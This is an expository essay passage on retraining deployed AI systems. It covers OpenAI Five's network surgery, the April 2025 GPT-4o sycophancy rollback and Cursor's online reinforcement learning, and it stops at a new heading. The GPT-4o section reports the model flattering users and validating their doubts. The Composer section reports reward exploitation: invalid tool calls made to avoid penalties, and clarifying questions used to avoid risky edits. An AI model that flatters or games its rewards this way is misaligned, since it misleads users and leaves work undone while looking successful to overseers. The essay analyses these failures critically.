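Two networks with equal outputs can nevertheless learn differently. Take a network with one hidden unit, which multiplies the input x by 2, and an output that multiplies the result by 3. At x = 1, the network gives 6. Suppose the right answer is 10, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.01. One training step changes the two weights as follows:

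incoming weight = 2 + 0.01 × 4 × 3 = 2.12

outgoing weight = 3 + 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 3.08

The output is now 2.12 × 3.08, or about 6.53.

Suppose that, before this step, an engineer adds a second hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0. The output is still 6. The training step changes the old weights exactly as before, but it also raises the new outgoing weight to 0.01 × 4 × 1 = 0.04. The new incoming weight stays at 1 because its correction is multiplied by the outgoing weight, which was 0 before the step. The enlarged network gives about 6.53 + 0.04 = 6.57. The table shows three other ways of enlarging the same network.

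| Network | Output before the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6.53 |
| New unit with incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 0 | 6 | 6.57 |
| New unit with incoming weight 3, outgoing weight 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
| New unit with both weights 0 | 6 | 6.53 |
| Old unit split into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight | 6 | 6.51 |

Before the step, all five networks compute 6x for every x, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. The random incoming weights have no effect on the output at first, but they determine how fast the network learns. If both weights of the new unit are zero, the unit never learns.

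With enough training on this example, all five networks would reach 10, because each can only multiply x by some number. A network like OpenAI Five's has many possible end points. A small difference after one update could also change a move, and so change the games the agent learned from next.

### Where exact copying was impossible

The team could not double the size of the memory layer without changing the agent's play. This layer feeds its output back into itself at every time step, so random new weights would have disturbed the play, while zero weights would have left the new units permanently identical. The researchers instead used small random weights, making them as large as they could without noticeably lowering the agent's TrueSkill rating. This rating was based on games against a fixed set of reference agents, and a difference of about 8.3 points meant that the stronger agent won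 about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers relied on this rating to check the network's largest enlargement, so they could have missed a small loss of skill.

During surgery, the team also had to deal with parts of the system's state outside the network. The optimizer, Adam, stored running averages that no longer fitted the network once its shape changed. After each operation, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the averages and the mix of games could settle before any weights changed. The team also had to convert all the stored older versions that served as opponents. These no longer learned, so if a conversion had weakened them, they would have stayed weaker for the rest of the run.

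The method could add parts to the network but seldom remove them, because removing a part usually changes the outputs. The agent therefore kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the team fixed at constant values. One leftover was a set of 128 learned numbers from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. While debugging a failed operation, a team member found that replacing these numbers with zeros made the agent win about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the change raised the chance of winning but hardly affected the reward. They could not explain why zeros were better, since changing the numbers in other directions always made the agent worse.

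### Phasing in new rules and actions

Keeping the network's outputs the same offers less protection when the game itself changes, because the same move can have different results. The team found that it could make some changes, including game upgrades, all at once and let the agent adapt. But where possible, it introduced a new feature by slowly raising the share of training games that included it from 0 to 100 per cent. If the agent's rating fell, the team reversed the change and tried again more slowly.

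The team's experience with Buyback, an action that lets a dead hero pay to return to the game at once, shows why. At first, a hand-written rule determined when to use it. When the team abruptly gave the agent control of Buyback, the agent used it worse than the rule had. In self-play, its teammates and opponents made the same mistakes, so it adapted its whole strategy to games in which everybody misused Buyback, and its skill dropped significantly. Berner and colleagues thought the agent would probably have recovered, but only by repeating a large amount of training.

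Phasing in the action resembles a staged rollout across training games instead of users. At first, most games still followed the old rule, so the agent could learn the new action without relearning everything else. Even then, it sometimes learned very quickly never to use a new action, and so never found the situations where the action helped.

### Rerun

After the match with OG, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights. Rerun used the final game version and network design from the start. It trained from 18 May to 12 July 2019.

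| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ten months, including 180 days of training | About two months |
| Computing used for weight updates (petaflop/s-days) | 770 by the match with OG | 150 |
| Game rules and network | Changed repeatedly | Fixed |
| Result when they played each other | Won less than 2% of games | Won over 98% of games |

A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a quadrillion operations a second. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as the original and became a much stronger player. It was still improving when the team stopped it, whereas the original had plateaued at a lower skill level.

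Surgery therefore met its immediate aim of letting the agent continue after each change without losing skill. But the checks compared the agent just before and just after an operation, so they could not show how good it would have become with a different history. The result suggests that the accumulated changes did lasting harm to the agent's performance. An agent that has learned to play well under old rules may have to unlearn some of its strategy when the rules change, and the long training run may also have reduced the network's plasticity. Berner and colleagues did not measure either effect.

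The comparison cannot isolate the effect of surgery, because Rerun differed from the original in other ways. It never trained on obsolete game versions, it followed a simpler schedule of learning settings based on lessons from the first run, and it avoided that run's failed experiments. Chance may also account for some of the gap, since there was only one full run of each kind. The size of the final network cannot explain the gap, because both agents had the same design by the end. To isolate the effect of surgery, the team would have needed another long run that started with the final network and settings but went through the same sequence of game versions as the original.

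The team could not have started with Rerun, because Rerun used the design and lessons that came from the original run. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the final task is known in advance, but they think it saves a lot of time when researchers are still developing the task.

Starting with everything in place also caused a problem that the original training run had avoided. The Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. The original agent first encountered it in November 2018 and kept improving. When OpenAI reran the training with the item available from the start, agents began to use it and their skill fell. Their skill kept rising when OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item.

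Berner and colleagues had seen no reason to expect the order of the changes to matter. Their untested hypothesis is that the original avoided the trouble because its team spirit had already reached 1 when the item was added. An item that changes hands can make rewards vary more, which makes it harder for the agent to learn how good its position is. If the hypothesis is right, the same addition can be harmless or damaging depending on an earlier change to the rewards, and a forecast based on the new item alone would miss the difference.

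### Growing networks since OpenAI Five

More recent experiments suggest that growing a network during training does not always leave it worse than one that starts at full size. In *Growing with Experience*, Fehring, Lindauer and Eimer (2025) trained reinforcement-learning agents that began with small networks and gained layers without any immediate change in their outputs. They outperformed agents that started at full size by up to 48 per cent on a task in the game environment MiniHack and up to 72 per cent with a simulated ant robot. These are the best results rather than averages, and the systems were far smaller than OpenAI Five. Still, the findings make it less likely that Rerun won simply because the original network had grown.

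Growth may also help a network keep learning. In Kong (2026), *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, networks that kept gaining random units while all their existing connections went on learning stayed accurate and did not lose plasticity. The proportion of silent units still rose continuously. Dohare and colleagues had found that silent units accompanied a loss of plasticity in networks of fixed size, but a rising proportion is evidently a less reliable warning of that loss in a growing network.

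Researchers now use similar methods to enlarge language models. *SCALE* (2025) widens a model by adding a block of zero weights, and proves that this leaves the original function unchanged. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking copies of a model's layers changes its outputs but still works well in practice. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) studies models made up of many specialised subnetworks, or experts. Accuracy immediately after growth fell less when the models gained experts than when they gained layers. The new experts are deliberately inexact copies, with a little random noise added so that they will specialise during later training.

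*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) examines how a laboratory should choose among several widened versions of a model when it can do only a little more training. As in the toy example, identical outputs don't help it choose. The evidence from language models is also still limited in scale. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026), for instance, every enlarged model was grown from the same 253-million-parameter model, and the largest has 857 million parameters.

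### SoftModel's gates for growth in service

OpenAI Five's team decided on each change itself, whereas *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes small networks that can keep growing while in service, under fixed rules for accepting growth. A working copy trains and grows while a committed copy serves users. Any added structure must leave the outputs unchanged at first, except that a new answer category slightly changes the probabilities of the existing ones. Added structure must also stay within a size budget and be logged. The working copy replaces the committed one only if it scores strictly higher on the most recent part of a set of examples kept out of training. The system rescores the committed copy each time so that both are compared on the same examples.

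In one group of tests, Xie inserted layers into serving networks 36 times. Every insertion left the outputs bit-for-bit identical, but the error then fell within the planned period in only 12 cases. The other 24 needed more training.

This delay made it hard to decide when to accept growth. Xie first used short trials to estimate whether extra capacity would be worthwhile. On a task where the data did not keep changing, all eight enlargements accepted this way were mistakes. A stricter rule reduced the mistakes to two, but it also suppressed useful growth. On a task that kept introducing new structure, the growing network beat a continuously trained network of fixed size in only one run out of five under the stricter rule, down from three. In a related experiment, a short trial could not detect the benefit of extra capacity, which was 0.009 in the short term, with an uncertainty of 0.017,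 but near 0.1 in the long term.

Xie then trained the enlarged candidate on the same data alongside the serving network, and replaced the serving network only if the candidate scored higher at a scheduled check. If the candidate did badly soon afterwards, the system could return to the earlier version. This avoided regretted changes in four of the five runs on the unchanging task, but on the other task the growing network still beat the fixed one in only one of five runs. The longer trial gave better protection against bad changes, but it also delayed good ones.

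The tests also exposed a fault in the rollback procedure. The saved state could change while the system might still need it, so a network whose training had gone wrong replaced the last good version. The error measured in service reached 11.38, compared with 0.65 once Xie enforced the rule that the saved state must not change.

Xie's strongest result for growth comes from a sequence of 40 image-recognition tasks. In all ten runs, the growing networks lost less of their ability to learn a new task than small fixed networks did. But Xie did not run a large fixed network on this test, so the benefit may have come from their greater size rather than from growing. In a separate test that did include large fixed networks, networks that grew averaged 58.0 per cent correct, while those that started at the maximum permitted size averaged 75.4 per cent. The grown networks were somewhat smaller on average,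 with about 7,100 parameters instead of 8,300. The difference is in the same direction as in Rerun, although the systems have little else in common.

Xie set the criteria for success before running the tests and reports many failures, which makes the positive results more credible. However, these results come from one independent researcher, from networks with only thousands of parameters, and mostly from three to ten runs per comparison. They support the mechanics of the gates in small networks but are weak evidence that gated growth would improve a large commercial system.

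The gate can also accept a change by luck. If ten candidates and the serving network are equally good, and chance alone decides their scores on the same examples, the probability that at least one candidate outscores the serving network is 10/11, ignoring ties. Xie recommends requiring a minimum margin and limiting how often the same examples are used, but leaves both to the operator.

Like Bing's logs, the held-out examples come from when the old version was in service, so they don't include people's reactions to the candidate.

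## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can use people's ratings of one version of a system to train the next. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using a reward based partly on such ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

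OpenAI changed GPT-4o in releases, including five major ones in its first year, and its weights stayed fixed between them. Some later products instead update several times a day from use. GPT-4o's feedback loop ran across releases, because users rated one release's replies and OpenAI used ratings to train another.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and appeared within days. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training and the tests.

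### From release to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

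By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Since the weights did not change during use, OpenAI could restore exactly the model it had used before. But that model, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had the problem. In March he had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because removing GG would also have removed its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

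GG was also a poor reference for judging its successor. If each of four releases were 5 per cent more flattering than the one before, every comparison with the previous version would show a small change, but the four changes together would make the model about 22 per cent more flattering. To detect this drift, a team also has to compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

The withdrawn update was in service for less than a week, so it can't explain most of the harm that people have since linked to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Some had used it for months, across several versions.

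### How separate improvements could combine badly

To train an update, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large dataset, trains it to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. Changing the weight of one signal therefore changes what the model learns from all of them.

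The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal puts the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the thumbs signal gets 30 per cent of the total weight, the frank reply still leads:

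0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9.

Another team proposes a different signal, also with 30 per cent of the weight, that happens to favour flattery by 3 points as well. Its separate test gives the same lead of 1.9. When OpenAI combines the two proposals, only 40 per cent of the weight is left for the primary signal:

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2.

Now the flattering reply scores higher. Reinforcement learning keeps making it more likely throughout training, so a lead of 0.2 could eventually change most of the model's replies. Both separate tests were accurate, but neither could have revealed the reversal. Similarly, the Atari agents collapsed only when they lost both sources of variety, so removing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

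Some of the changes may have affected the model other than through the reward. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that the training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The two explanations are compatible, because a signal can be too strong only relative to the other signals.

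### What each check found before launch

OpenAI did test the combined model, so its checks had a chance to catch the problem.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, with some tests on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
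| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model, judged by experienced staff | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version each day. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

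None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of its launch process. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The accounts disagree about how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and, citing three employees, that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The discussion may never have become a formal objection. If so, managers got a weaker warning from the formal record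 than their staff had given one another.

Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update when the only evidence against it was some testers' impressions. They launched it because the users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was less independent than it looked, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and to judge the result. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces flattery, which then scores as an improvement in the test. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias. Neither version learned during the test, so shared training data did not cause the problem.

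An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users, that would be 70 people. If the new version harmed all 70 and they all switched from approval to disapproval, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some might not disapprove, because a person may welcome a chatbot that agrees with their delusion.

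OpenAI therefore made two mistakes. It had no test for a known problem, and it overruled testers who had noticed something wrong. A sycophancy test corrects the first mistake and would have given managers a number to weigh against the A/B results. It does little about the second, because the next unexpected fault will probably be one that no test covers. To catch such a fault before release, somebody needs the authority to delay a launch because of testers' impressions. Those impressions are sometimes wrong, so some delays will be unnecessary. A company should record how often testers' worries prove justified so that it knows how far to trust them.

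### What OpenAI promised

In its second account, OpenAI said it would:

- treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure better how well models follow the Model Spec;
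- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose among several personalities.

OpenAI did measure sycophancy in its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, gives scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the main model's replies showed sycophancy 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o's for free users, and 75 per cent less often for paying users.

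OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. Part of the improvement may therefore be limited to the kinds of flattery the scoring method detects, and a model could learn subtler kinds that it misses. Testing on samples from real conversations as well as fixed prompts reduces this worry, but OpenAI scored both itself and called the figures from real conversations preliminary.

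In October 2025 OpenAI introduced new evaluation sets for sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm but contains no sycophancy score. Its tests use long simulated conversations that develop in response to the model's replies. They can catch problems that a single reply would not reveal, but a model that praises a hopeless business plan could pass all of them. The safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) follow the same pattern, so readers can't use these reports to tell whether ordinary flattery rose or fell after GPT-5.

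It is less clear whether behaviour problems now block launches. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's self-harm tests. On one set of deliberately difficult prompts, 88.4 per cent of its replies complied with policy, down from 93.6 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model, reporting that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm during online experiments, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As in April 2025, OpenAI launched a model despite a warning, with good results from live use, but this time the live test measured undesirable replies rather than users' approval.

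In September 2026 OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI presents the evaluation as protection against harmful cyber actions, so it is weak evidence about how the company would treat an overly agreeable personality.

There is clearer evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to announce small updates. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI had announced a change to make GPT-5.5 Instant's replies more natural and easier to read. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI announced in its release notes for 29 October 2026 that an update to GPT-6 would reduce excessively flattering language for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan. So OpenAI was still correcting flattery eighteen months after the rollback. It has also kept its promise about personalities, and users can choose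 one such as "candid" or "friendly".

### Independent measurements

Outside researchers have generally found newer models safer, although they have mostly studied mental health rather than flattery. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still failed to recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the model responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

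Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes two further studies. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results support OpenAI's claim of progress, but neither study tested its figure of 69 per cent.

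According to Tom's Guide, researchers in a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 gave personal dilemmas to 11 models, including ChatGPT, and found that the models sided with the user 49 per cent more often than humans did. Sycophancy was therefore common across models and not limited to one company's faulty update.

### Should user approval be a reward?

Users often know things that a company's tests miss. They can tell whether a reply solved their problem, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings also come from far more situations than experts could think to test. In April 2025, users' complaints after the launch exposed the fault, so a company that ignored its users would have taken longer to find it.

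Users can approve of replies that don't benefit them. The 2,400 participants in the *Science* study preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right. If flattery also makes people trust the model more, the model can raise its future ratings by changing its users, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call steering. Collecting more ratings would then strengthen the effect.

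How often people return is similarly poor evidence that they benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often.

These objections are strongest when user approval is used both to train the model and to test it. A team can reduce the risk by using ratings mainly to find failures, and by judging the trained model with measures that don't depend on whether users liked it. OpenAI's sycophancy score is one such measure, though also using it as a reward creates a milder version of the same problem.

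OpenAI still uses approval as a training signal. GPT-5 launched with a router, which decides which model should answer a question and continually learns from use. Its training signals include users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measured correctness. OpenAI is also under commercial pressure to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Filips (2026) reports in *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* that the state's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that it concealed sycophantic features that keep people on the service. The state has not yet proved this claim.

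Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to emphasise, might be a better reward than an immediate rating, because a person who follows bad advice may regret it a month later and give it a low rating. But a team that waits a month for each rating learns much more slowly, and by then many other things will have affected the user's life. A user who still believes the flattery after a month will also still rate it highly.

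## Language models trained on live use

OpenAI used people's ratings of one release of GPT-4o to train the next. A few companies now complete a similar process within hours, collecting reactions to a language model, adjusting its weights and deploying the new version. The best-documented example is the code editor Cursor. Its developers have described how they train two models on live use and how one of the models learned to exploit its rewards.

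### Which models learn from use

The largest general-purpose models don't learn this way. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026, companies freeze a model's weights when they deploy it. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading text from a separate database, and praising it for a good answer doesn't change its weights. In June 2026, Patel complained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that laboratories still throw away their most valuable data. A 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint also describes weights as static after release.

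*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training. The laboratories may also not need live learning. Patel explains their reasoning that a model can already use any text that fits in its current session, so if six months of work fitted, it could learn a job without changing its weights.

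By mid-November 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from users' conversations, although Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. Google Research (2026) published a method for making such updates, the sleep framework, on 27 October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in short-term memory. It then sleeps, which means it stops taking input, trains newly unlocked parameters on that information, and practises on examples it has generated itself. In Google's tests, such a model learned new languages one after another with almost no loss on the earlier ones. The framework is published research, not a product, but if Google did release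 it, engineers could at least test the model at a fixed point after each sleep.

OpenAI has been separating training from use more strictly. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with a safety review before a model can advance. It also says frontier training should take place without live internet access. Training a model while it works online for users would break this rule, though OpenAI could still log conversations and train on them later.

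Even frozen models affect the data used to train later models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, mentions language models that claim to be a different company's model. This probably happens because developers collect training text from the web, where the other model's conversations are common.

Some narrower products learn faster. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an open model to their work applications, collect data on its performance and retrain it automatically. The legal company Harvey uses the service to teach models about contracts.

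### Tab and the 25 per cent threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. This account and the later one about Cursor's other model come from the company itself.

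Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25 per cent. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25 per cent. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

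Changing the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5 would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. This structural change would not immediately affect the model's suggestions. After further training, the model would stop making suggestions where p was between 25 and 50 per cent, and would then collect almost no data about those situations. If programmers later came to welcome such suggestions, the model would have little chance to learn this.

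The training method adjusts the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)].

Here s is the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward and π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that action. For each action, the gradient of log π gives the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. Multiplying by the reward makes successful actions more likely and the others less likely. The average is correct only if the actions came from the model being adjusted, but after one update, they came from the previous version. Bottou and colleagues corrected for such a mismatch at Bing by reweighting the logged data. Cursor avoids it by deploying the new version and collecting fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

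Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28 per cent higher. If both figures are relative and the number of opportunities stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, but they would reject about 49 instead of 70. The improvement would then be almost entirely fewer interruptions, which was what Cursor wanted. The figures aren't evidence that Tab became much better at finding useful edits.

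Another way to reduce interruptions is to filter the suggestions. According to an outside analysis from 2022 that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score suggestions on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor chose to change the main model instead, because it already had a much richer representation of the code. The drawback is that Tab's tendency to withhold suggestions is spread across its weights, so engineers can't switch it off as quickly as they could a filter.

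### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's other model, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* why Cursor began training it on live use. Coding models usually train in simulated environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate. Training on live use removes the need to simulate that person.

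One cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users who leave the choice of model to the editor's "Auto" setting.
2. The editor records how they respond, over interactions that add up to billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and makes the change.
5. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
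6. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported the following results from A/B testing.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or how long an edit had to survive to count. They also don't say whether the first two measures were part of the reward. If they were, the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, where users' approval served both to train the model and to judge it.

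Training on live use can correct a model's mistakes soon after it makes them, because the data come from the current model or a very recent one. Ostrovski and colleagues found that agents that learned only from another agent's play lacked this correction. But frequent updates also limit what a test can observe. At one version every five hours, Cursor would release 144 in a month, leaving no time for a week-long A/B test of each. Users typically react within an hour of an edit, so a security flaw found three months later cannot affect the reward. By then, hundreds of updates may have built on the behaviour that produced the flaw.

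Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours or less often. They will then judge finished work, which should make each judgement more informative. The company is also exploring versions trained for particular organisations, which would fit their users better but would each need their own tests.

### How Composer exploited its rewards

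A model exploits a reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first arose from missing data. When Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed instruction to read a file, Cursor originally discarded the example. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without the model planning them. Suppose that on one kind of hard task, the model makes a real attempt 95 per cent of the time and an invalid call 5 per cent of the time. Most attempts fail, so training makes attempts less likely. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so invalid calls become more likely, although none has earned a reward. If training halves the odds of an attempt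 five times, invalid calls rise to about 63 per cent.

Cursor corrected this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the team noticed the problem or how long it lasted.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. If the user would keep the edit 40 per cent of the time, editing has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking earns more. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed it back towards editing, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring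 and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

Tab was designed to give a reward of zero for making no suggestion, because a programmer who is typing can carry on without one. Composer's users have asked for work, so a similar zero reward gave the model a way to avoid doing it. An engineer who had seen the rule succeed in Tab could easily have expected it to be safe in Composer.

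The editing rate was a useful check because it measured Composer's behavior rather than its score. The tests before each release might have missed the change, since a model has little need to ask questions when a benchmark's tasks are fully specified. Both repairs were also structural changes made while the system was learning, so their later effects needed the same monitoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploitation more likely but also easier to detect. The model can exploit every part of the product, from data collection to the reward calculation. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each exploit reveals a fault that developers can fix. The argument is reasonable for faults that annoy people, but it fails for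 behaviour that users like but that harms them later, as with flattery, or that harms somebody else. Cursor itself found the two published cases, so they are no evidence of how many it missed.

### Outside evidence

Nobody outside Cursor appears to have verified the reported gains. When the company released the first Composer model in October 2025, the developer Willison could find no way to call it except through Cursor's editor (*Composer*, 2025). That makes it hard to run a large independent test. Cursor also updates the model often, so an outsider's results may describe a version that users no longer have.

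*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a loop similar to Cursor's that RLinf, an open-source training project, built for Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The software records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or does nothing for ten seconds. This shows that outsiders can turn ordinary keystrokes into rewards without training a separate model of people's preferences, but it doesn't test Cursor's figures. An incidental choice such as the ten-second limit can also shape what the model learns. A programmer who spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion counts as having rejected it, which may favour short ones.

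The system has probably changed since March. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June 2026 that SpaceX had acquired Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and that the next model was being trained from scratch with ten to twenty times as much computing as earlier ones. So the published gains are a poor guide to how live training would affect the new model.

### When a safety test goes out of date

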